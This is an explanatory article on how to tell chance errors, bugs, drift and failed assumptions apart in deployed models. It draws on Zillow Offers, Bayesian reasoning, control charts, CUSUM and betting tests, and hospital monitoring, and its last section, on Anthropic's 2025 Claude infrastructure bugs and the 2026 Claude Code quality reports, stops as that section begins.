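# Noise or failed assumptions: how to read a deployed model's anomalies

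## What an anomaly in a deployed model can mean

A deployed model is a statistical or machine-learning model that people use to make real decisions, such as a bank's estimate of its possible losses or a hospital's automatic warning that a patient is getting worse. Every such model makes errors, and the people who run it expect most of them. An anomaly is an output or outcome they did not expect. It can come from chance, a bug, a change in the world since the builders collected their data, or a false assumption in the model's design, and these causes often look alike at first. Factory engineers, statisticians, machine-learning researchers and philosophers of science have worked on telling them apart.

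### Zillow Offers, 2021

The American property company Zillow faced the problem in 2021, with several hundred million dollars at stake. Its Zillow Offers business bought houses directly from their owners, then renovated and resold them. CNN (2021) reported that the company priced a house by combining its automated valuation, the Zestimate, with facts from the owner and the prices of comparable homes nearby, and then inspecting the house in person.

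Zillow would own each house for a while, so it needed to know more than today's price. *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles* (Carlson, 2021) quotes chief executive Rich Barton as saying that the plan "was underpinned by the need to forecast" house prices three to six months ahead. Zillow publicly aimed to keep its average profit per house, before interest, within 200 basis points (2%) of breakeven. For $400,000 houses, that meant an average gain or loss of no more than $8,000.

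The first anomaly was an unusually high profit, which averaged 576 basis points in the second quarter of 2021, nearly three times the upper limit. In Zillow's *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), the finance chief, Allen Parker, attributed 353 basis points of the improvement over a year earlier to cheaper renovation, holding and selling, and the other 312 to low purchase costs relative to resale prices. The executives put the second part down largely to a hot market and expected it to fade. Barton said of prices that "it's hard for us to keep up with it". He and Parker expected the average profit to return to the target range in the second half of the year. Meanwhile Zillow had launched a new valuation model and strengthened its offers, and it bought a record 3,805 houses, more than double the previous quarter's number.

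Then house prices began rising much more slowly, while Zillow was buying faster than ever. It bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In its results of November 2, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses and announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. In a shareholder letter that Vice quoted, the company admitted to forecast errors "in both directions by much more than we modeled as possible".

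On the November call, Zillow (2021) told investors why it was closing the business instead of retraining the model. Barton raised the option of blaming freak events, adjusting the models and pressing on, but called it naive to assume that no such events would happen again. He thought the company could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. But Zillow Offers could make steady money only if it grew to ten or twenty times its size, and when management put the errors it had now seen into its financial plan for a business that large, the plan showed a high likelihood of endangering the whole company at some point. Other reasons included a shortage of renovation labor and the fact that only about 10 percent of serious sellers took Zillow's offer.

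In February 2022 Zillow (2022) reported fourth-quarter write-downs of only $93 million, because houses had resold for more than it had predicted in November. Although the higher prices could suggest that management had panicked, they also meant that Zillow had made another large forecast error within three months, this time by being too pessimistic. It still lost an average of 619 basis points per house sold that quarter.

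### Four readings, four responses

An anomaly allows four readings, and each calls for a different response.

| Reading | What has happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error | A sound model has made an error of a kind and frequency its builders should expect | Leave the model alone |
| Local fault | Something specific and repairable has gone wrong outside the model's basic assumptions, such as a bug | Find it and repair it |
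| Drift | The incoming data, or the relation between inputs and correct answers, has changed over time | Retrain on recent data |
| Assumption failure | A basic premise of the model is false | Rebuild on other premises, or withdraw the model |

Chance cannot explain Zillow's 576 basis points. Suppose the forecast for a single house typically missed by 10 percent, and the misses were independent. Over the 2,086 houses Zillow sold in the second quarter, they would largely cancel out, and the typical error of the average would be 10/√2086 percent, or about 22 basis points. The actual figure is far larger, even after subtracting the operational savings, so the misses must have had a common cause.

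A local fault is harder to rule out. Neither executive named a bug, but the company had strengthened its offers and introduced a new valuation model just before the market turned. A company that is closing a division also has some reason to blame an unpredictable market rather than its own bidding.

There is good evidence for drift. Fortune (2021) cited Bank of America figures for houses priced between $250,000 and $500,000, the range where Zillow seems to have been most active. Year-over-year growth in the number sold peaked at 48 percent in May 2021 and then fell to about 3 percent. A model trained on the boom would lead Zillow to overpay in the months after it.

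The fourth reading concerns a different premise, that forecasts could stay accurate enough in any market Zillow was likely to meet for the company to hold billions of dollars' worth of houses. Retraining on 2021 data would not make that premise true, because the next shock might not resemble the last one. Drift and assumption failure probably both occurred. The price model drifted, and the financial plan around it relied on a false assumption about how large the model's errors could get.

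### What the builders take for granted

Most deployed models rest on at least five premises, which their builders seldom write down.

- The target measures what matters. The target is the quantity that the model predicts. A perfect estimate of today's house price would still have been the wrong target for Zillow, which needed the price at resale.
- The inputs suffice. Whatever settles the answer has to leave some trace in the data. Carlson argues that no one could have foreseen a pandemic sending so many young people to look for houses at once.
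- The relation between inputs and answers is stable, or at least changes slowly enough for retraining to keep up.
- Errors are independent, so that one miss tells nothing about the next.
- The data pipeline works. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, collected reports of how often it needs attention. The developers of Firebird, a system that helps the Atlanta Fire Department choose buildings to inspect, had to join 12 datasets in which the same address could appear in different formats and spellings. In network security, some tools that assign labels (the correct answers from which a model learns) were wrong almost 100 percent of the time for certain applications.

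A broken pipeline is usually a local fault, and a change in the relation between inputs and outcome is drift. A wrong target or a missing input is an assumption failure, because more data of the same kind won't fix it. When errors depend on one another, the model may be right on average while its owners badly underestimate how much can go wrong at once.

### Misspecification, and why rare events are no proof of it

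Statisticians have an exact term for one kind of false premise. A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, which training sets. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of machine learning in physics, write θ for the parameters, Θ for all the values they can take, $P_\theta$ for the model with a given setting, and $P^\star$ for the process that really generates the data. The model is misspecified if

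$$P^\star \notin \{P_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\},$$

that is, if no setting of the parameters matches the real process. Think of fitting a straight line to a curve. Training can change the slope and the height of the line, and more data will locate the best line more precisely, but nothing will make it bend.

Misspecification and assumption failure overlap but are not the same. A model can predict its target perfectly even when the target is the wrong one. Nearly every useful model is misspecified in some small, known way that does no harm if its builders allow for the extra uncertainty.

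Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn against treating any startling event as evidence of misspecification. An outlier is a single case that the model rates as improbable, and a rare event that occurs at its predicted rate is a successful prediction. For example, a lender's model might give each of 100,000 loans a one-in-a-thousand chance of default. Each default is an outlier and may shock the loan officer who approved it, but the model predicts about 100 of them. A total of 400 defaults, or of only 10, would be evidence against the model. So would 100 defaults that all came from one town, if the model treats borrowers as independent. One case is seldom enough to show that the rate or pattern of events differs from what the model predicts.

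A model can also pass every available test and still have the causes wrong. In the physicists' definition, $P^\star$ includes the causes at work as well as the data they produce, but tests can compare only the data. Predictive checks have the same limit, since they compare real data with data simulated from the fitted model. For example, a house-price model that simply extends last year's growth would do very well over a long, steady boom, though it contains nothing about why prices rise. Its flaw would show only when whatever was driving prices up stopped. Zillow had tested its belief in forecasting on historical data and in simulations before relying on it. Passing such tests could show that the forecasts worked in the conditions those data covered, but the data from before 2020 did not cover a pandemic.

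### How evidence adds up

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each result should change a team's belief that an assumption has failed. Suppose the team puts the probability of failure at 1 percent before it sees any results, and the model errs in 2 percent of cases if it is sound and 6 percent if the assumption has failed. The odds of failure start at 1 to 99. Each new case multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the assumption has failed divided by its probability if the model is sound. An error multiplies the odds by 0.06/0.02 = 3, and a correct answer multiplies them by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96.

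A single error, taken alone, moves the odds to 3 to 99, which is a probability of about 3 percent. For a batch of 100 cases with $k$ errors, the odds are

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 3^{k}\times\left(\frac{0.94}{0.98}\right)^{100-k}.$$

| Errors in 100 cases | Probability of a failed assumption |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 4.5% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 10 | 93% |

Five errors are two and a half times as many as a sound model makes on average, but the team should still think failure unlikely. The 95 correct answers are evidence that the model is sound. With eight errors, the probability of failure rises to 59 percent. A sound model would make eight or more errors in only about one batch in a thousand, but the probability of failure is no higher because the team began by thinking soundness 99 times as likely as failure.

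The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If all eight came from one corrupted file, they count as roughly one piece of evidence, and the probability should be much closer to 3 percent than to 59 percent.

The team also has to write down in advance which errors count, in which cases, and how often they should occur if the assumption has failed. A sound model makes five or more errors in about one in twenty batches of 100 cases. If a team splits its customers into 50 groups of 100 and then looks for the worst one, it has a better than 90 percent chance of finding a group with that many errors, even if the model is sound.

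The calculation compares a sound model with one that errs 6 percent of the time, but a bug could produce that rate just as well as a false premise could. Suppose the team had initially given a local fault a 5 percent chance, a failed assumption 1 percent and a sound model 94 percent, and that either problem would raise the error rate to 6 percent. After eight errors, the probabilities are about 75 percent for the fault, 15 percent for the failed assumption and 10 percent for a sound model. A problem is now very likely, but a fault is still five times as likely as a failed assumption, because both produce errors at the same rate. To tell them apart, the team needs evidence that would differ between them, such as whether the errors stop after a repair.

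Applied to Zillow, this reasoning would have given an early warning but no diagnosis. Thousands of houses all depended on the same market forecast, so each quarter supplied closer to one observation than to thousands. But the company had written down its limits beforehand, and profits had already exceeded them before the second quarter. If management had counted favorable misses as misses, it would have had grounds to slow its buying in early August, with nearly two months of the third quarter left, but not yet to close the business.

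### The cost of each mistake

Someone who mistakes chance for failure will retrain a good model on noise, or withdraw it and use something worse. Particle physicists have made this kind of mistake often enough that they require a result so extreme that chance alone would produce it with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recount two findings that looked strong but did not last: claims in 2003 to have found a new particle, the pentaquark, and a surplus of photon pairs at the Large Hadron Collider in 2015.

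The opposite mistake is to explain away a real failure, and the resulting loss tends to grow with time, as Zillow's did with every house it bought. If a needless withdrawal causes a loss of $C$ and an ignored failure causes a loss of $L$, withdrawal has the lower expected loss once the probability of failure exceeds $C/(C+L)$. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, and the team in the example should wait for its eighth error. If ignoring a failure causes twenty times the loss, the threshold drops to just under 5 percent, which five errors barely miss and six easily exceed. Quality engineers settle a similar trade-off in advance when they set control limits, the bounds around a process's normal variation.

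Looking for a mundane explanation of an anomaly is not the same as explaining it away. In 1998 two teams of astronomers set out to measure how fast the expansion of the universe was slowing down and found that it was speeding up. They and their colleagues checked for dust, calibration errors and biased selection before they accepted that the standard model of the cosmos was wrong. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, made similar checks and traced the result to faulty timing equipment. In both cases, researchers tested the mundane explanations in ways that could have ruled them out. Zillow's explanation for its second-quarter profits, a hot market that would cool, was also testable, because it implied that profits would return to within 200 basis points of breakeven. By the fourth quarter they had fallen below that range, and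 the company owned about 10,000 houses.

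## Control charts and tests that run without end

Factories had to distinguish noise from real problems long before anyone deployed a machine-learning model. A telephone plant in the 1920s made millions of parts a year, some of which always failed inspection, and its managers had to decide which bad months to investigate. The physicist Walter Shewhart set out a method for this in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), and quality engineers still use it. The method needs only a record of results over time, so it also works for a model's daily error rate.

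### Chance and assignable causes

Shewhart asked his readers to write the letter "a" over and over, trying to make every copy the same. They would fail, because the paper, the pencil and the hand all vary slightly. Yet each person's letters would be similar enough to recognize as theirs. Shewhart used the term "chance causes" for the unknown influences behind such variation. He called a process "controlled" when past experience lets people predict, within limits, how it will vary. An "assignable cause" is a specific one that people can find and remove, such as a worn tool in a factory or a bug in a model's data feed.

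Shewhart wrote that no statistical theorem could show where to draw the line between chance variation and variation with a specific cause, so he relied on experience. Engineers set limits around the monthly defect rates of about thirty mass-produced telephone parts and looked for a cause when a rate fell outside them. Between 1923–24 and 1926, the average share of defective parts fell from 1.4 to 0.8 percent. Other improvements at the plants may have helped, but the result suggests that points outside the limits are worth investigating.

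Shewhart had less evidence that searching for causes is a waste of time when results stay inside the limits. In one of his examples, engineers measured the electrical resistance of a new insulating material 204 times, found several results outside the limits, and removed several causes. In the next series every result stayed inside, and the engineers found no other causes to remove despite considerable further work.

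### Why adjusting a stable process makes it worse

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who built on Shewhart's work, used the word "tampering" for adjustments that people make in response to chance variation. He showed the harm by dropping marbles through a funnel onto a target. If the funnel stays above the target, the marbles scatter around it. Suppose the experimenter instead moves the funnel after each drop to cancel the last miss, shifting it 3 inches left when a marble lands 3 inches too far right.

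Write $e_t$ for the chance part of the miss on drop $t$. The correction always leaves the funnel at $-e_{t-1}$, so the next marble lands at

$$x_t = e_t - e_{t-1}.$$

Each result now contains two chance misses instead of one. If they are independent, the variance doubles and the typical miss grows by 41 percent.

Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* tabulates Deming's results for 15 drops. The worst miss was 5 units with a fixed funnel and 10 with the correction. When Deming measured each correction from the target instead of from the funnel's current position, the marbles swung from one side of the target to the other, and the worst miss reached 16.

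Shraim's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes a similar result from students using a catapult. Their shots varied most when they kept adjusting the catapult to hit a mark 80 inches away. The variation fell sharply when they stopped the catapult from moving during launches and agreed on one way of holding and releasing it.

A team that shifts a model's decision threshold every morning to cancel yesterday's excess errors is moving the funnel. Retraining after every bad day carries a similar risk. But the funnel experiment assumes that the target stays still. If the target drifted steadily, an experimenter who never moved the funnel would miss by more and more. Deming's advice therefore applies only to a stable process, and the team needs a way to check whether its process is stable.

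### A control chart for an error rate

Suppose a team checks 500 of a model's decisions every day, and over a long period 4 percent of them have been wrong. On an average day that makes 20 errors. If the errors are independent, the daily error rate has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.04\times 0.96}{500}}\approx 0.0088,$$

or 0.88 percentage points. Shewhart put the control limits three standard deviations either side of the average, which here means about 1.4 percent and 6.6 percent. The team plots one point a day and investigates if it sees 34 or more errors, or 6 or fewer. A very low count matters too, because it may mean that the system for recording errors has broken.

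On a normal curve, 0.27 percent of results fall outside three standard deviations, so a sound model checked once a day would raise a false alarm about once in 370 days (about 420 by the exact binomial calculation). The mean number of checks before an alarm is called the average run length. It is only an average, and the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is about 63 percent.

Shewhart chose three standard deviations mainly because experience suggested that it was about right for balancing the cost of searching for nonexistent trouble against the cost of missing real trouble. A team whose model can kill someone might choose narrower limits and accept more false alarms. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2023) notes that most research assumes an average run length, the average number of samples before a false alarm,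 of 200 or 370, although the right number depends on those costs. Two researchers who monitored mosquito counts for signs of dengue chose an average of ten years before a false alarm.

Control limits must come from data on how a process behaves. Zillow's band of 200 basis points around breakeven was the range the company wanted, so engineers would call it a specification limit. A process can be stable and still miss its specification every day. Bank regulators use a method related to the control chart when they count the days on which losses exceed a model's forecast.

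Suppose the true error rate rises to 5 percent. The average day then brings 25 errors, well short of 34. The chance of crossing the upper limit on a given day is only about 4.7 percent, so the alarm takes about 21 days on average. By then the model has made roughly 100 more errors than it would have at the old rate. A jump to 10 percent would almost certainly trigger the alarm on the first day. Shewhart's chart catches large, sudden changes quickly, but it is slow to catch small, lasting ones because it treats each day separately.

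### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the excess errors. If $x_t$ is the number of errors on day $t$, the total is

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k),\qquad S_0=0,$$

and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The usual choice of $k$ lies halfway between the normal level and the level the team wants to catch, here 22.5 errors. At an error rate of 4 percent the total tends to fall by 2.5 a day and keeps returning to zero. At 5 percent it tends to rise by 2.5 a day.

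If $h=20$ and a week of trouble brings 26, 21, 28, 24, 30, 23 and 27 errors, the total runs 3.5, 2, 7.5, 9, 16.5, 17, 21.5, and the alarm goes off on the seventh day. The highest daily count, 30, is below the Shewhart limit of 34. On average, this CUSUM detects the rise to 5 percent in about 8 days and raises a false alarm about once in 700 days.

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, works in a similar way but forgets gradually. With $r_t$ for the day's error rate, it is

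$$E_t=w\,r_t+(1-w)E_{t-1},$$

starting from the normal rate of 4 percent. With $w=0.2$, today's rate gets a weight of 20 percent, yesterday's 16 percent and the day before's 12.8 percent. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the limits can be tighter. Once the average has been running for a while, they are

$$0.04\pm L\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{w}{2-w}},$$

which for $L=3$ gives 3.1 and 4.9 percent. This EWMA catches the rise to 5 percent in about 9 days.

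Many engineers instead keep the Shewhart chart and add run rules, which treat certain patterns inside the limits as alarms. One popular rule is eight days in a row on the same side of the average. If each day is equally likely to fall on either side, such a run occurs once in $2^8-1=255$ days on average. Combined with the usual limits, the rule gives a false alarm about every 150 days. A well-known set of four rules adds to these two an alarm for two out of three days beyond two standard deviations and another for four out of five beyond one, on the same side of the average. This set catches the rise about as fast as the CUSUM does, but a sound model sets off a false alarm every three months.

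| Method | Average days to a false alarm | Average days to catch a rise from 4% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limits | 370 | 21 |
| Limits plus eight in a row | 150 | 11 |
| Limits plus all three run rules | 92 | 7 to 8 |
| CUSUM, for rises only | 700 | 8 |
| EWMA | about 550 | 9 |

The figures are approximate. Adding a second CUSUM to detect falls in the error rate would produce some extra false alarms, but the pair would still produce fewer than the plain three-sigma chart. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend running a Shewhart chart together with a CUSUM or an EWMA, since each compensates for the other's weakness.

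### Betting against the model

Every method in the table eventually raises a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Ordinary significance tests have the same problem. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, applied to new data every day, has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days. A team that wants to check as often and for as long as it likes, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below 5 percent, needs a different kind of test.

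Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each decision that the model will get it wrong. The odds are fair if the model errs in exactly 5 percent of cases. After $t$ decisions the gambler's wealth is

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error rate, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the outcome. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a bet of 2, an error multiplies the wealth by $1+2\times0.95=2.9$, and a correct answer multiplies it by $1-2\times0.05=0.9$.

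At an error rate of exactly 5 percent, the average multiplier is $0.05\times2.9+0.95\times0.9=1$. At a lower rate, it is less than 1. In either case, the gambler can get lucky for a while but can't expect to make money. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the model errs more than 5 percent of the time.

The French mathematician Jean Ville worked out in 1939 how strong that evidence is. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20 units, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is $q$. Then the average final wealth is at least $20q$. In a game that is fair or worse, no stopping plan can raise that average above the starting unit, so $q$ is at most 1/20. In general, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds even if the team checks after every decision, indefinitely.

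If the true error rate is 10 percent, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$0.1\ln 2.9+0.9\ln 0.9\approx 0.0116$$

per decision. Reaching 20 takes growth of $\ln 20\approx3.0$, or roughly 257 decisions, although individual runs vary a great deal.

The size of the bet matters. A gambler who always bets 2 tends to lose money at any error rate below 9 percent, because the many small losses outweigh the few large wins. A model that errs 7 percent of the time would therefore probably never set off the alarm, even though it violates the 5 percent tolerance. If the true error rate is 10 percent, the best bet is about 1.05, which multiplies the wealth by 2 after an error and by 0.947 otherwise. The wealth then reaches 20 in about 145 decisions. The two multipliers are the likelihood ratios 0.10/0.05 and 0.90/0.95, the same kind of ratios used earlier to update the odds of a failed assumption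 under Bayes' rule. But the gambler would need to know the model's true error rate to choose the best bet.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, let the data choose. Their monitor looks for harmful shift, a change in the data that raises the model's error or loss beyond a stated tolerance. Before each decision it sets the bet to

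$$\lambda=\frac{\hat\mu-\varepsilon}{\hat\sigma^2+(\hat\mu-\varepsilon)^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the average and variance of the losses so far. The bet never exceeds $1/(2\varepsilon)$, and it is zero whenever the average loss is within the tolerance. At a steady 10 percent error rate it settles near 0.54, and the wealth then needs about 180 decisions to reach 20.

The researchers tested the monitor on photographs with a growing share of images from a foreign collection, on satellite pictures taken in the five years after the training data ended, and on readings from a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. They allowed a 10 percent loss and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. Among the methods that limited the chance of a false alarm, the betting monitor was generally the quickest on all three datasets. A plain running average of the losses, which had no such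 limit, responded faster but raised too many false alarms.

With this bound, the test is slow to detect a failure that follows a long period of good performance. A gambler who always bets 2 and watches 100 decisions at a 4 percent error rate will typically have 0.003 units left, and will then need about 760 decisions at 10 percent to reach 20. The adaptive bet protects the wealth but still reacts late. After 1,000 decisions at 4 percent, it takes about 200 at 10 percent to bring the overall average above 5 percent, and betting can't resume until then. Timans and colleagues shorten the delay by using only recent losses to set the bet, but warn that a short window makes false alarms more likely.

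*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks in steps such as running code. A separate model scores each step. The wealth is the probability of the scores so far if the run will fail, divided by their probability if it will succeed. Because the researchers have to estimate this ratio, Ville's bound does not strictly apply, so they set the alarm threshold from past runs known to have succeeded. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, they need at least 59 such runs. Across six datasets and three agents, the method caught more failing runs than the alternatives and controlled false alarms better. On one dataset, stopping flagged runs early preserved up to 90 percent of an agent's accuracy while using 80 percent of the tokens, the units of text it processes.

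### When predictions change the outcome

All these methods need labels, and the model's own predictions sometimes change those labels. (Detectors that compare incoming data with the training data need no labels, but they measure something else.) *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that predicts whether a patient will return to the hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high predicted risk may schedule a follow-up appointment within five days. If the appointment prevents the readmission, the correct warning is recorded as an error.

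The obvious monitor is a CUSUM on two recorded rates: the share of high-risk patients who return and the share of low-risk patients who don't. If doctors mostly treat the patients the model rates high-risk, the raw data make the first rate look too low and the second too high. The study compared this naive monitor with six that correct for the doctors' choices. The six combine three standards with two ways of collecting data.

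The simplest standard requires the two rates to stay above fixed levels on average. A stricter one applies the same test to subgroups of patients. The strictest requires that predicted risks be no more extreme than the real ones in any subgroup. For each standard, the hospital can either let doctors decide who gets an appointment or assign appointments partly at random. With random assignment, the hospital can correct for treatment under the two simpler standards by weighting patients, so that a patient who had a one-in-four chance of getting the treatment they received counts as four. Without random assignment, the hospital must estimate those chances from the doctors' past decisions and assume that its records include everything relevant that influenced them.

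In simulations, the researchers changed the relation between patients' characteristics and their risk at the 500th patient. They created twelve scenarios by varying the size of the change, the patients it affected and the treatment it applied to. They set each monitor's limit so that it had a 10 percent chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. The naive monitor was the fastest when the change affected everyone and among the slowest in some other scenarios. Even where it was fast, its detections were partly spurious, because the recorded accuracy of its high-risk warnings had already dropped when doctors began using the model, before the simulated change.

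Among the six corrected monitors, those that checked for extreme predictions consistently detected the change best. Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those without one. Feng and colleagues therefore considered it reasonable to check for extreme predictions using ordinary hospital data. That advice is based on simulated patients and on doctors who follow the model closely, so a real hospital would need to run its own simulations first. The standard also makes alarms harder to interpret, because an alarm can mean that the model has got worse or that its predictions never matched the real risks.

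### From an alarm to its cause

An alarm is evidence that something changed, but the same alarm can have many causes. A rise from 20 to 25 errors a day could come from a broken input, a new group of customers, stricter graders or a false assumption that has started to cause errors. Zwetsloot and colleagues complain that most research on new monitoring methods overlooks diagnosis.

The last day a CUSUM was at zero is a rough estimate of when the trouble began, and the team can compare that date with its record of software releases and supplier changes. The team can also check whether the errors cluster in one region or product. But if it ran 50 charts, one per group, each with an average run length of 370 days, they would together produce a false alarm about once a week.

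The absence of an alarm is even easier to misread. Suppose 4 percent of patients have a disease, and a screening model answers "healthy" for everyone. If it screens 500 patients a day, its error rate will stay around 4 percent, and its chart will look like that of a model that makes 20 ordinary mistakes a day. The model is in control but useless, because it never detects the disease. Shraim quotes Deming's warning that "a process may be stable, yet turn out faulty items and mistakes". In Deming's view, improving such a process requires a fundamental change to it, which for the screening model would mean a rebuild.

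A betting test does better in one respect, because it compares the model with a tolerance people have chosen rather than with the model's own past. It would eventually detect a model that had always erred 10 percent of the time when its owners allowed only 5 percent. It would still pass the screening model, whose error rate stays below 5 percent, so the team would have to measure missed diseases separately.

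Problems in the baseline data, which a team uses to set control limits, also distort those limits. In Shewhart's insulation measurements, the standard deviation of the whole set was 465 megohms, but an estimate from the variation within small groups of consecutive measurements was only 328. The difference came from shifts between the groups, which were what he wanted to detect. Limits based on the larger figure would have been 42 percent wider and would have hidden some of those shifts. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise teams to study the baseline data closely before they start monitoring, and to remove unusual values only when they can link them to an assignable cause.

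Even a clean baseline can be inaccurate if it is short. If the team estimates the error rate from only 20 days of data, it could easily get 3.8 percent when the true rate is 4. The upper limit then drops to just under 32 errors a day, and false alarms arrive about every 140 days instead of every 420. Updating the baseline can also hide a gradual increase in errors. If the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each month and the team recalculates its limits monthly, the rate can double from 4 to 8 percent in 40 months while the chart shows little unusual.

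All the error-rate calculations above also assume that errors are independent. If every customer sends the same request twice, errors come in pairs, and the 500 daily decisions contain only 250 independent results. The true standard deviation is then 41 percent larger than the formula gives, and a sound model sets off a false alarm about once a month. When results depend on earlier ones, a common remedy described by Zwetsloot and colleagues is to model the dependence and chart only the variation it doesn't explain. A team that does this should also check why the errors move together, because a shared cause may be the failure it is looking for.

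Ville's bound also fails for the paired requests. It requires the chance of an error to be at most 5 percent given everything that has already happened, but after the first error of a pair, the second is certain, so the gambler could bet heavily on it and win every time. Counting each pair as one result would restore the bound, but someone would first have to notice that the requests come in pairs.

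## User complaints about Claude and ChatGPT: product faults and a wrong objective

Control charts need someone to count the errors, but companies that run AI assistants can check only a small share of the answers they send to millions of people, so they also rely on complaints. Some users complain every week, whether or not anything has changed. In 2024, users of Anthropic's assistant Claude twice complained that it was getting worse. The Decoder reported that Anthropic denied this in April, and that in August Anthropic employee Alex Albert said an investigation "does not show any widespread issues". The denials may well have been correct, but a company that gets used to such complaints can easily dismiss the ones that follow a real fault.

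### Three infrastructure bugs, 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's systems began mistakenly sending about 0.8 percent of requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. Those servers gave worse answers. McAllister (2025) explained on Anthropic's behalf in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* that a routine change on August 29 to how the company spread work across its servers greatly increased the number of misrouted requests. At the peak, on August 31, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were affected.

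Two more bugs had appeared on August 25 and 26, both on servers that use Google's AI chips. One was a configuration error that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and some code contained syntax errors.

The other bug did the reverse and sometimes removed the most probable token. Claude writes one token at a time by estimating a probability for every possible next token, keeping the most probable ones and picking among them at random. Parts of the software did this arithmetic at different levels of precision, so they could rank different tokens highest, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for one form of the problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper bug in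 a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools changed the failures. The errors looked random to a user, but a model working correctly would not have made them.

Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. It began investigating in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations, which are standard sets of test tasks, had not shown the decline. McAllister gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the finished work can miss the mistake. The evaluations were not sensitive enough, and Anthropic did not run them continuously on the systems that served real users, where the routing error occurred. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

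The complaints were confusing because the fault affected users so unevenly that one could honestly report that Claude had become much worse while another saw no change. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, but on Amazon's cloud service the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18 percent.

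Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4 and finished distributing the fix two weeks later. It also removed the faulty shortcut from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had been unable to reproduce the bug there. The company thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for the detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

### Why the total hides a fault

Some invented rates show how little of the routing bug would have appeared in an overall figure. Suppose that 2 percent of normal responses are bad, and 20 percent of those from the wrong servers. If a share $s$ of all requests goes to the wrong servers, the total rate of bad responses is

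$$0.20\,s+0.02\,(1-s).$$

The total is 2.1 percent when 0.8 percent of requests are affected, and 4.9 percent when 16 percent are affected. In the first case, a tenfold increase for the affected users raises the total by only about 7 percent of its normal value.

A team that grades 500 responses a day and uses the usual control limits would investigate when it found 20 or more bad responses in a day. A model with no fault would reach 20 about once in 320 days, and a model with 0.8 percent of its requests misrouted would reach it about once in 150 days. At that rate, the team's control chart would have had about a 15 percent chance of raising an alarm between August 5 and August 29. At the peak, when an average day had 24 bad responses, it would probably have raised one immediately.

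Now suppose the team knows which servers produced each response. Fifty responses from the wrong servers contain 10 bad ones on average, compared with 1 in 50 from normal servers. Normal servers would produce 10 or more bad responses in about one of every 20 million samples of that size. Statisticians call splitting the data this way stratification, and the overall rate a pooled rate.

Because the team is searching many groups, it needs a stricter limit, but that limit will still usually catch a severe fault. Suppose the team divides its traffic into 60 groups, grades 50 responses from each, and investigates any group with 7 or more bad ones. The chance of any false alarm across the 60 groups is about 0.4 percent, and the rule has a 90 percent chance of catching a group in which a fifth of the responses are bad. If the team instead drew 3,000 responses at random from all its traffic and looked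 only at the total, the routing bug would add about 4 bad responses to the usual 60, while chance alone typically moves that total by 8 in either direction.

Drawing equal numbers from each group also matters, because a random sample of 3,000 would include only about 24 responses from a group that receives 0.8 percent of the traffic. The 50 responses from each group should come from 50 different conversations, because misrouting followed a user from one message to the next.

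### Three changes to Claude Code, 2026

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would also run evaluations continuously on its production systems. In early March 2026 it began investigating new complaints about Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), these too were "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback" at first, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. Anthropic eventually found three causes, all in the product around the model.

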